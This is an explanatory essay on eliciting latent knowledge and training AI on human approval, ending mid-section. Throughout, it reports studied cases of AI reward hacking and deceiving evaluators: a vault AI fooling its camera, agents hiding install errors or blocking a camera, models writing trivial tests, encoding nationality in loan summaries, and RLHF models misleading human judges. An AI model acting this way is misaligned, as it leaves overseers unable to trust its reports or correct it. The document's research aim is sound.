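# Eliciting latent knowledge: how people could judge the actions of an AI model that knows more than they do

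## What is the proposal for judging a model that knows more than its overseers?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of getting an AI model to report what it knows about the world when people ask, including things they could not have found out themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and gave it the form researchers have discussed since. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report in December 2021, is a non-profit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests. Its researchers use "alignment" to mean, roughly, training powerful models to be helpful and honest so that they don't end up trying to manipulate people.

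Developers today train AI systems using human judgments, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a good plan. People called overseers judge what the model produces, and training pushes the model towards the kinds of outputs they judged well. An overseer's approval is the score she gives a proposed action, based on what she knows when she judges it. An "action" can be anything the system might do, from writing a paragraph to sending a long series of commands to machinery. The weakness of approval is that an overseer can only mark a plan down for faults she can see, and a capable enough model may have worked out things about the plan that she has not.

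### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train on approval. In its common form, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs people would pick. They use the reward model because paying people to judge every output would cost too much. The original model, called the policy, then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. AI companies routinely use RLHF on language models before releasing them.

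Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and his later defence of that work explains much of the thinking behind ELK. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Developers then train the model to produce actions that score well. Alternatives include writing out human values as a formal utility function, or formally specifying what it would mean for an AI to have a low impact on the world. He grants that simple versions of his own approach will run into difficulties and may turn out to be totally unworkable. One difficulty is that consequences are hard to evaluate. Another is that a model might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could correct it, which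 is known as a treacherous turn. ELK is mainly a response to the first difficulty.

In December 2022, a LessWrong user asked how ARC planned to use ELK. Christiano answered that ARC hopes to train AI systems on one measure: "How much do we like the actions proposed by this system?" He said this is just RLHF if the overseers know everything the model knows. The worry is about cases where the model understands something they don't. In those cases, ARC hopes to use ELK to get the key information out of the model, so that the overseers can understand what the action would lead to and decide whether they want it.

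Under this proposal, the model reports what would happen if an action were taken, and the overseers decide whether they like that outcome. Training still relies on the overseers' approval, but ELK gives them better information to base that approval on.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors explain the problem with a toy scenario, which they call a simplified caricature. The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a vast number of sensors and actuators, which are devices the building can use to act on an intruder. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she has no idea how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them for her.

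1. A predictor, which is a trained model, takes in what the camera has shown so far together with a sequence of actions the vault could take. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes them.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look. They do not have to follow the actions, many of which are far too complicated for that. A further model learns to predict their judgments, much as a reward model does in RLHF.
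3. A search procedure goes through many action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

Let *c* be the camera record so far, *a* a sequence of actions, *P*(*c*, *a*) the video that the predictor forecasts, and *J* the judgment people would make of a video. The search looks for the *a* that maximizes *J*(*P*(*c*, *a*)). The weakness is that this expression depends on the diamond only through the predicted video. The arrangement protects the diamond as long as actions whose predicted videos look good also keep it safe.

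The camera can show a diamond even when the real one is gone, because a complicated plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, a simulated thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human observer sees a diamond and rates the run a success, and training then moves the system towards helping thieves tape photographs to cameras. The AI may be perfectly able to stop the thief, but training rewards it only for good ratings, which it gets whether the observer sees the real diamond or a photograph.

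Another small difference is that the retelling's vault learns by trial and error from ratings, whereas the ARC report's vault searches over predicted videos. Christiano says in an answer on LessWrong that the same difficulty arises in both designs, whether developers train a system directly on approval of its actions or train an evaluator and then search for actions that it scores highly. Both designs optimise hard against a human judgment that is based on incomplete information.

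"Eliciting latent knowledge" describes the predictor as working in two stages. The predictor first figures out what is going on in the vault, then turns the result into a predicted video. The report proposes that developers attach a second output (a second "head", in neural network terms) to the first stage and train it to answer questions. This added part is called the reporter. Because it shares the first stage's computation, it has access to whatever the predictor has figured out, including things that never appear on screen.

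The overseers watch a video forecast in which the diamond appears safe, and they also ask the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they reject the plan. They do not need to find out how the tampering would have worked, or to understand anything else about the model. If the reporter answers honestly, the vault could search through plans as powerfully as before, and fooling the camera would not get a plan approved.

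All of this depends on the reporter being honest. Developers want a direct translator, which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, but they may get a human simulator, which says what a person would believe after seeing the same video. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement accompanying the report, therefore describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

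### What the model "knows"

Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not show in its ordinary outputs. In an imagined but plausible exchange from Astral Codex Ten, someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The person then asks whether breaking a mirror really brings bad luck, and the model answers that this is only a superstition. The model already had the correct information, but its first answer did not reflect it because training had taught the model to continue text in likely ways, and sentences about broken mirrors often end in bad luck.

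In the mirror example, a second question is enough to bring the information out, and anybody can check the answer. The vault example is harder because the predictor produces videos, and the overseers cannot question it until someone has built a reporter. Even then, they cannot check what the reporter tells them about a plan they do not understand.

Christiano and colleagues infer from the predictor's accuracy that it knows about the tampering. Suppose it correctly predicts what the camera will show after a complicated plan has cut the camera off from the room. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere, because the picture no longer depends on what is happening in the room. Their working test for knowledge is similar. A model most likely knows that its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did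 not occur. This test does not depend on whether models have beliefs in the way people do. But a predictor could use the information in a form that matches no human concept, and then it might be hard to tell from its internal state that the camera was tampered with. Much of their report is about this problem.

The Alignment Research Center also keeps the questions modest. It describes the goal of ELK, roughly, as giving models an incentive to answer honestly when the question is straightforward and the model knows the right answer. One such question is whether a diamond is in a room. This is an objective fact about the outside world, and people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is really there. For harder questions, such as whether some strange and distant future would be good, the center sketches a separate idea called indirect normativity, which defines what an AI should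 aim at through the judgments people would reach later, under good conditions.

### Why ARC looks for a method that works in the worst case

ARC's researchers want a training method that works in the worst case, however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn. People would ordinarily deal with a camera that might mislead by installing more cameras or hiring more attentive people to watch them. The researchers don't object to these measures, but they want a method that still works if the AI can get around the sensors.

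In practice, the research is a game between two roles. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter. A "breaker" then describes a possible world in which that training would produce a reporter that gives clearly false answers despite knowing better. The breaker's world has to be logically consistent and physically possible, but it does not have to be likely. If the breaker finds one good counterexample, the builder has to start again. The method may also use only a little more computation than it would take to train the same system without it. This limit matters because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" predicts strong incentives to build systems that choose plans nobody can follow, and many developers would skip a safeguard that needed much more computation.

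The authors set such a severe standard mainly because they fear running out of time. A method that works on AI systems of about human ability may fail soon afterwards, particularly if it relies on the systems being unable to outsmart people, and clear warnings may come only when the danger is already close. If AI progress is very fast, there may be no time to develop a replacement. The standard is also practical, because the authors can work through many simplified cases quickly on paper, without waiting for experiments on messy real models. They suspect that a method for the worst case might even be easier to design than one that merely works in practice.

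This standard is open to question, because a training method could fail in some contrived world and still make honest answers much more likely in ours. Someone who expects very capable systems soon might sensibly prefer to rank methods by how much each one lowers the risk. Christiano and colleagues don't really deny this, and write that some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly tested and would probably play a role in any practical attempt. When the breaker wins a round, it means the method isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still be useful.

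In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be well on the way to a solution, or would at least understand clearly what makes the problem difficult. ARC offered prizes for outside proposals in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. When LessWrong's editors last revised their description of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in January 2025, they still called it an open problem.

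The proposal rests on two claims that need separate arguments. The first is that training a model on its overseers' approval is sound as long as the overseers know what the model knows. The second is that when they know less, honest answers from the model would make the method sound.

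## Why is training on approval just RLHF when the overseers know what the model knows?

Suppose the vault's overseers know everything that its AI system knows about each plan. A system trained on their approval then scores highest by proposing the plan that is best given everything it knows. Ordinary RLHF is enough in this case, and the developers don't need a separate way to get information out of the model. The argument takes a few lines of probability theory.

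### The argument

Let *a* be an action the model could take, and let *U*(*a*) be how good its consequences would be according to the overseers' values. Nobody knows *U*(*a*) for certain in advance, because it depends on how things turn out. Let *I_H* be what the human overseers know when they judge the action, and *I_M* what the model knows when it chooses one.

The overseers' approval is the value they expect the action to have, given what they know:

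approval(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*) | *I_H*]

E stands for expected value, and the bar means "given". To calculate the expected value, the overseers would average how good each possible outcome of the action is, weighted by how probable that outcome is given their information.

The model may not know exactly what score the overseers will give, since they might know things that it doesn't. Training rewards it for choosing the action with the highest score it can expect, which is E[approval(*a*) | *I_M*]. Now suppose that *I_H* contains *I_M*, so the overseers know everything the model knows and perhaps more. The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory, then gives:

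E[approval(*a*) | *I_M*] = E[*U*(*a*) | *I_M*]

The left side is the score the model should expect an action to get, and the right side is how good it should expect the action to be. These are equal for every action, so the action with the highest expected approval is also the best one the model could pick given its information.

Here is the vault again with some numbers, which are invented for illustration. Let *U* be 1 if the diamond is safe afterwards and 0 if it isn't, so that the expected value of *U* is just the probability that the diamond is safe. The system is considering three plans, and these are the probabilities given everything it knows:

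- Bar the door: 0.80.
- Trap the robber: 0.95.
- Put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera: 0.05.

Overseers who know what the model knows give the plans exactly these scores. They know that the camera would be filming a picture, so they score that plan at 0.05, even though the picture would look perfect on screen, and choose the trap.

The argument also works if the overseers know more than the model. Say they have inspected the door frame and the model has no information about its condition beyond a 20% chance that it is rotten. They will score the plan to bar the door at 0.40 if the frame is rotten and at 0.90 if it is sound. The model can't predict which score it will get, but it should expect an average of 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.80, the same as its own estimate. It could expect more than 0.80 only if it had reason to think the overseers were too optimistic. But they would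 have that reason too, and would already have lowered their score.

The overseers don't need to know how things will turn out. Christiano's Arbital post *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseers need to know everything the AI knows "and nothing more", because they only have to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

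Strictly speaking, the overseers don't need to know everything the model knows. According to *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a LessWrong wiki entry, maximizing the overseer's score is equivalent to maximizing *U* from the agent's point of view whenever the score is an "efficient" estimate relative to the agent. Roughly, this means the agent can't predict which way the score will be wrong. For example, the vault's overseers don't need to know the colour of the trap's wiring if the colour doesn't affect whether the trap works.

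### Knowing the facts is not enough

In standard probability theory, anyone who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them. Real overseers miss some of these consequences, so *I_H* has to include the model's conclusions as well as its data.

An overseer can be smarter than an agent and have all the same facts, yet not know something the agent found out while working. "Informed oversight" gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands in only part of its solution. The overseer sees the same starting grid, but there may be many ways to fill it in, and the solution she finds probably won't match the agent's. So she can't easily tell whether the agent's partial answer belongs to any complete solution.

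The same thing could happen in the vault. The overseers might have every sensor reading and the full list of commands in the trapping plan, but not have worked out that those commands would close the right doors in the right order. Showing the overseer the agent's thought process along with its action might help, but jessicat notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent thinks.

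Researchers have tried to define more precisely when an overseer is well enough informed. *Towards formalizing universality* defines "ascription universality", which roughly means that a question-answering system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. If a team of people and AI assistants had this property relative to the vault's AI, *I_H* would contain *I_M* in the sense the argument needs.

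### Training a policy or searching for a plan

The argument applies whether developers train a policy on approval or, as in the SmartVault, search for plans that a learned evaluator scores highly. If training and search both work perfectly, they produce the same plan.

Suppose a policy starts by choosing each of the three plans a third of the time. Its average approval is (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.60. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions that score above the current average more likely and those that score below it less likely. At first, barring the door and trapping the robber both become more common, while the picture becomes rarer. Once the policy almost never chooses the picture and splits its choices evenly between the other two, the average is about 0.875. Barring the door is now below average, so it becomes rarer too, until the policy almost always chooses the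 trap.

The evaluator scores the three plans at 0.80, 0.95 and 0.05, and the search picks the one scored 0.95 in a single step. Both procedures look for the action with the most approval, so the same argument applies to both.

### Approval-directed agents

The idea of choosing actions by expected approval is older than RLHF on language models. Christiano proposed it in 2014 as an alternative to giving an AI a goal and having it pursue that goal by whatever means work. His post, which survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

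The drawback Christiano saw is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. If Arthur plays chess, he should make moves that are actually good, but Hugh may not recognise them. Christiano proposed making Hugh more capable. The ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after thinking for a very long time, with powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also judge decisions in much finer detail than he could if he had to do the work himself. And one approval-directed agent could help Hugh oversee a more powerful successor. In the notation above, these are all ways of enlarging *I_H*.

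The post also explains why a rating has to reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he crosses. But a collapse would be far worse than a delay. Christiano recommends a very low rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for being too cautious. The iterated-expectations argument meets this requirement by defining approval as an expected value of *U*. Common RLHF data meet it less fully, because a comparison between two outputs records which one a person preferred but not by how much. The reward model has to infer the size of the gap from patterns across many comparisons.

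*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and four co-authors, 2017) used RLHF to train agents on people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. Using real judgments made the approach practical, but it also meant that people judged what an agent had already done, whereas Hugh rates an action that Arthur is considering.

### Judging an action before or after it is taken

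An overseer can score a plan before anyone carries it out, or she can wait and rate the result. If she waits, her rating is E[*U*(*a*) | *I_H*, *o*], where *I_H* is everything she knew before and *o* is what she observes afterwards.

If the overseers know what the model knows, it doesn't matter much whether they rate a plan before or after seeing its outcome. By the same law as above, the later ratings average out to the earlier approval score. Some runs of the trapping plan will end with a stolen diamond and a low rating, but the average over many runs is still 0.95. Waiting gives the overseers more information about each run, but it doesn't change which plan has the highest average rating.

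When the overseers know less than the model, its action can influence the observation they use to rate it. If an overseer looks only at the screen after the vault has put the picture in front of the camera, she will give a high rating even though the pedestal is empty. An overseer who judges the plan beforehand, however, needs a good reason to approve putting a picture there. Even if she doesn't realise that the plan is a trick, she can refuse to reward a step that makes no sense to her.

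### MONA: an experimental test of judging beforehand

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it trains each action on later rewards as well as the immediate one. An agent can therefore learn to use one step to weaken the system that will score the next.

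MONA trains each action only on its own score, which combines any immediate reward with an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to predict that benefit, because the score must not depend on what the action actually leads to. RLHF on a chatbot already works similarly when people rate one response at a time.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same step-by-step scores for both. Language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash did the first two, and a simple simulated agent did the third.

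- **Writing tests and code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code.
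- **Loan decisions.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
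- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for extra reward. The fully short-sighted MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues judged summaries by their results instead of by predicted approval. They ran a separate, frozen copy of the model on each summary and scored the copy's decision. The hidden hints about nationality came back, because the model being trained had learned to write summaries that nudged the frozen copy towards the high-scoring decision. The researchers also warn that an overseer who consults a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, could have a similar problem. Traders might notice the hidden hint and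 correctly predict a high score without mentioning the hint, so the overseer would have an accurate forecast but still not know what the action does.

MONA's results on the programming task may depend on how the tests were graded. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's co-authors, why a short-sighted model wouldn't also write trivial tests, since it was supposed to get credit for any correct test. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the language model grading the tests implicitly favored thorough ones. His team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He defended the grader as a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge the tests perfectly but finds it odd when they are all the same. If his explanation is right, MONA needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers the good first step to the bad one.

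Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer who judges an action beforehand has to predict what it will lead to, and she can be wrong. She might approve the first paragraph of a book because she expects the book to sell well, without realising that it will turn into propaganda for AI. Short-sighted training would then reward the first step in a long and harmful plan. MONA doesn't rule this out, and it isn't meant to stop reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model can still write code that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer.

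MONA also limits what a model can learn to do. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its value surprised people. They suggest the method for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, but don't recommend it for today's.

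*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, returned to the camera task. In the original team's released data, a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and took the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, compared with none under MONA. Those approval scores came from a perfect overseer, so Heath replaced them with scores from a model that had learned from examples. The best such run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it either.

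### Problems that shared knowledge does not fix

The iterated-expectations argument assumes that overseers turn what they know into accurate scores. People score inconsistently, but some inconsistency is harmless. If the model can't predict when an overseer will be too generous and when she will be too harsh, her errors don't change the score it should expect.

Predictable bias does change which action training favours. Suppose the overseers dislike elaborate plans and always take 0.20 off the score for the trap. The trap now gets 0.75, so training favours barring the door, which gets 0.80, even though the overseers know everything the model knows. Chatbots can similarly learn to tell users what they want to hear because people rate agreeable answers highly. Overseers may also want different things, and then there is no single *U* until somebody decides how to combine their preferences. A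 model under strong pressure to win approval might find proposals that distort people's judgment as soon as they read them, a risk Christiano acknowledges in Arbital's post on abstract approval-direction.

A reward model adds errors because it learns from a limited sample of judgments and extrapolates to the rest. The more plans the search considers, the more these errors matter. If the vault's search covers a thousand bad plans along with the trap, and the evaluator mistakenly gives just one of them a score of 0.99, the search will pick that plan. Heath cites work by Gao and colleagues that found this pattern in language models. As they trained the models harder against a learned reward model, performance on a more trustworthy measure first rose and then fell. Well-informed overseers can at least catch such a mistake when they see the chosen plan. They score it correctly, and the developers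 add that score to the training data.

Finally, the argument describes which behaviour training rewards, but a model may behave differently in situations that training never covered. Christiano noted in 2014 that agents that maximized approval in test cases might not do so in general, just as evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans do not reliably maximize their number of descendants.

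## What goes wrong when the model understands something the overseers do not?

When the vault's AI system knows something its overseers don't, the plan with the highest expected approval may not be the best plan. The iterated-expectations argument needs *I_H*, the overseers' information, to contain *I_M*, the model's. If it doesn't, the two sides of the equation can come apart, and by a different amount for each action. Call that amount the gap:

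gap(*a*) = E[approval(*a*) | *I_M*] − E[*U*(*a*) | *I_M*]

A positive gap means the model should expect the overseers to overrate the action. Training rewards the model for expected approval, which is the action's expected value plus its gap. If every action had the same gap, this would do no harm, because the same action would still rank first. But if the gap varies, training will favor a worse action over a better one whenever the worse action's gap is larger by more than the difference in their expected values.

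### The view from the camera

Suppose the vault's overseers no longer know what the commands do. They judge each plan by the screen alone, rating it 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. A plan's expected approval is then the chance that the camera shows the diamond. The table adds that chance to the earlier example, again with invented numbers.

| Plan | Chance the diamond is safe | Chance the camera shows it | Gap |
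|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the door | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Trap the robber | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Put up a picture | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The overseers now choose the picture. The vault seems slightly better to them, and their average rating is 0.04 higher than with the trap, but the chance that the diamond survives is 0.90 lower.

The camera is a reliable guide to the first two plans, so overseers who tested it only on those would have found no fault with it. But a search for the plans that look best on camera will also find plans for which the footage is misleading.

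Overseers can't solve this just by being suspicious of plans they don't understand. Suppose they can follow the plan to bar the door, but they see the trap and the picture only as thousands of commands to actuators. Because they know a plan might involve tampering, they subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any plan they can't follow. The picture still ranks first if the penalty is below 0.19, and barring the door ranks first if it is above 0.19. The trap never ranks first, because the overseers can't tell it from the picture and must penalize both equally, which leaves it 0.04 below the picture. A large enough penalty does keep them from choosing the picture, but it also keeps them from choosing the trap, which is the best plan.

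### When the gap does harm

The overseers need to know whether the camera is filming the room, but they don't need to know facts that don't affect the score, such as the colour of the trap's wiring. The model might not know what the camera is filming either, and the overseers could still be misled. A system that learns by trial and error could happen to put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, get a high rating and repeat the action without representing the difference between a diamond and a photograph. The harm would be the same, but ELK could not help because the model would have no such knowledge to report.

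The optimisation also has to be strong enough to find a plan with a large gap. A wider search is more likely to find one, just as it is more likely to find a reward model's errors. Well-informed overseers can correct those errors once they see the chosen plan, but overseers who judge by the camera see a diamond on the screen and confirm the mistake.

Finally, faking a good result has to be easier than achieving one. If the picture fooled the camera only 90% of the time, the trap would score higher, and the overseers would get the right plan despite their ignorance. This is probably one reason RLHF works as well as it does on ordinary tasks, where a correct answer is often the easiest way to get a good rating.

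### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for agents that act over many steps. In their model, the agent's actions take an environment through a sequence of states *s*. The return *G*(*s*) adds up the rewards for that sequence and measures how good it is by the human's values. A policy π makes some sequences more likely than others, and its true score, *J*(π), is the average return of the sequences it produces.

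The human evaluator sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file instead of everything that happened on a computer. She knows that she is seeing only part of it. She therefore forms a belief *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)), which gives a probability to each sequence *s′* that might have produced the observation, and judges by the return she expects:

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) *G*(*s′*), summed over all sequences *s′*

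This is approval as defined earlier, with the observation and her prior beliefs as her information. In RLHF she compares pairs of observations. Lang and colleagues assume that the bigger the difference in expected return, the more reliably she prefers the observation with the higher one, following a standard formula called Boltzmann rationality. With unlimited comparisons, the learning algorithm can infer the differences in *G*_obs from how often she prefers each observation. Ordinary RLHF treats these as differences in *G*, so it trains the policy to maximize *J*_obs(π), the average of *G*_obs. Lang's post about *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains that a policy that does well on *J*_obs makes the human believe that good sequences happened, whereas doing well on *J* requires making them probable.

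For each sequence, the human may overestimate or underestimate the return:

- Overestimation error: *E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*_obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*))
- Underestimation error: *E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*_obs(*s*))

Averaging these over the sequences a policy produces gives *E*⁺(π) and *E*⁻(π). Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, and they use the truly optimal policy as the reference. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its *E*⁺ and *J*_obs are both higher than the reference's, so it looks better partly because the human overrates it more. It shows **overjustification** if its *E*⁻ and *J* are both lower than the reference's, which means the agent has given up some real value to make the human underrate it less.

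The main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. If one policy is optimal by *J* but not by *J*_obs, and another is optimal by *J*_obs but not by *J*, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. The proof uses the fact that *J*_obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ for any policy. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one RLHF selects for raises *J*_obs and lowers *J*, so *E*⁺ must rise or *E*⁻ must fall. A rise in *E*⁺ is deceptive inflation, because *J*_obs has also risen, and a fall in *E*⁻ is overjustification, because *J* has also fallen.

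In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, co-author Scott Emmons explained both failures with an example from his childhood. His parents ask him to clean the house, but he would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Taking a detour with the broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television, is overjustification, because it shows them he is working but slows him down and annoys them. Emmons added that the definitions deliberately leave out what an agent knows or intends. An agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation just by learning, through trial and error, to do things that give people false beliefs.

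### A worked case: hiding error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. It has installed a graphics driver and can install a second package, CUDA, either normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. It can also skip CUDA. The evaluator sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppresses errors, and a failed normal installation produces an error. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either skipped it or hid a failure, and the evaluator assigns probability *p*_hide to a hidden failure.

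Suppose a working installation is worth 10, skipping it 0, a visible failure −6, and a hidden failure −8 because the user has to track it down later. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time and *p*_hide is 0.25. The evaluator then values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

| Option | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −2 |
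| Install normally | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. The evaluator is somewhat suspicious, but half the time she sees a success, and the rest of the time a log that looks much less bad than an error message. The agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only when *p*_hide exceeds 0.75.

More suspicion can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the installation now succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should skip it, and *p*_hide is 0.9. A log that doesn't mention CUDA now looks like a cover-up and gets −7.2. Installing normally gets −4.4 on average, and installing with errors hidden gets about −5.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation it should have skipped, because a log that shows a failed installation scores better than one that doesn't mention CUDA. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in one simulation with *p*_hide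 at 0.9. In other simulations of this example, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where their theory predicted.

Suspicion would work if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about how the environment works. *J*_obs would then equal *J*. She wouldn't need the log, because she could work out how well the policy does on average. The paper calls this case unrealistic. For the vault, it would mean knowing what the AI system does with every command, which the overseers don't know.

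### Interpreting feedback through what the human believes

Even when overseers can't avoid false beliefs, developers might be able to allow for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early RLHF experiment, in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only hovering between the ball and the camera. If developers know that an evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, they can infer from her approval that she wants it to grasp the ball, and train it to do that.

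Lang and colleagues had already tried a simple version in the 2024 paper. They gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs and tested it in four settings of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't contained enough information to guarantee it.

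The missing information can be hard to recover. In the CUDA example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, an average of 10 fits values of 10 and 10, but it also fits 0 for a normal success and 20 for one with errors suppressed. An algorithm that settled on 0 and 20 would teach the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs. Lang and colleagues use the term ambiguity for the set of all changes to the return function that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. More comparisons can't remove the ambiguity, but in some cases there is none, and then small errors in the model of her beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

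Lang and Forré describe a person's beliefs in terms of features, the high-level properties people care about, because nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of states inside a computer. A person's feedback on an observation is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes the feature is present times how much she values it. The true return is the same sum, with her beliefs replaced by the features that are actually present.

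In the vault, the features might be "the diamond is in the room" and "the door is broken". An overseer gives a video a 1 when she sees a diamond behind an intact door, and 0.7 when she sees a diamond behind a broken one. If she believed what she saw, the diamond adds 1 to her score and a broken door subtracts 0.3. The picture plan leaves neither a diamond nor a broken door, so its true score is 0, even though she would have given it a 1. This works only if her beliefs vary enough across the videos. If the door were broken in every video, developers couldn't tell how much she minded.

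The method assumes that developers know which features matter to the overseer, how strongly she believes each one is present after any observation, and which ones are present in the actual sequence of events. The last assumption is the most troublesome for ELK. To give the picture plan a 0, the training system needs the information that the diamond is gone, expressed in the overseer's terms. If that information comes from the model, someone has to translate the model's knowledge into human concepts, which is the problem ELK is meant to solve.

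Lang and Forré relax the first two assumptions somewhat. Developers could use a different set of features, as long as some linear translation turns them into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, and they describe this suggestion as preliminary.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

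In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with real people to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing even if nobody designs the training to do so.

In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from the general preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Its reward depended on whether its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

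The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

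| | Questions, reward model for the task | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of human judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
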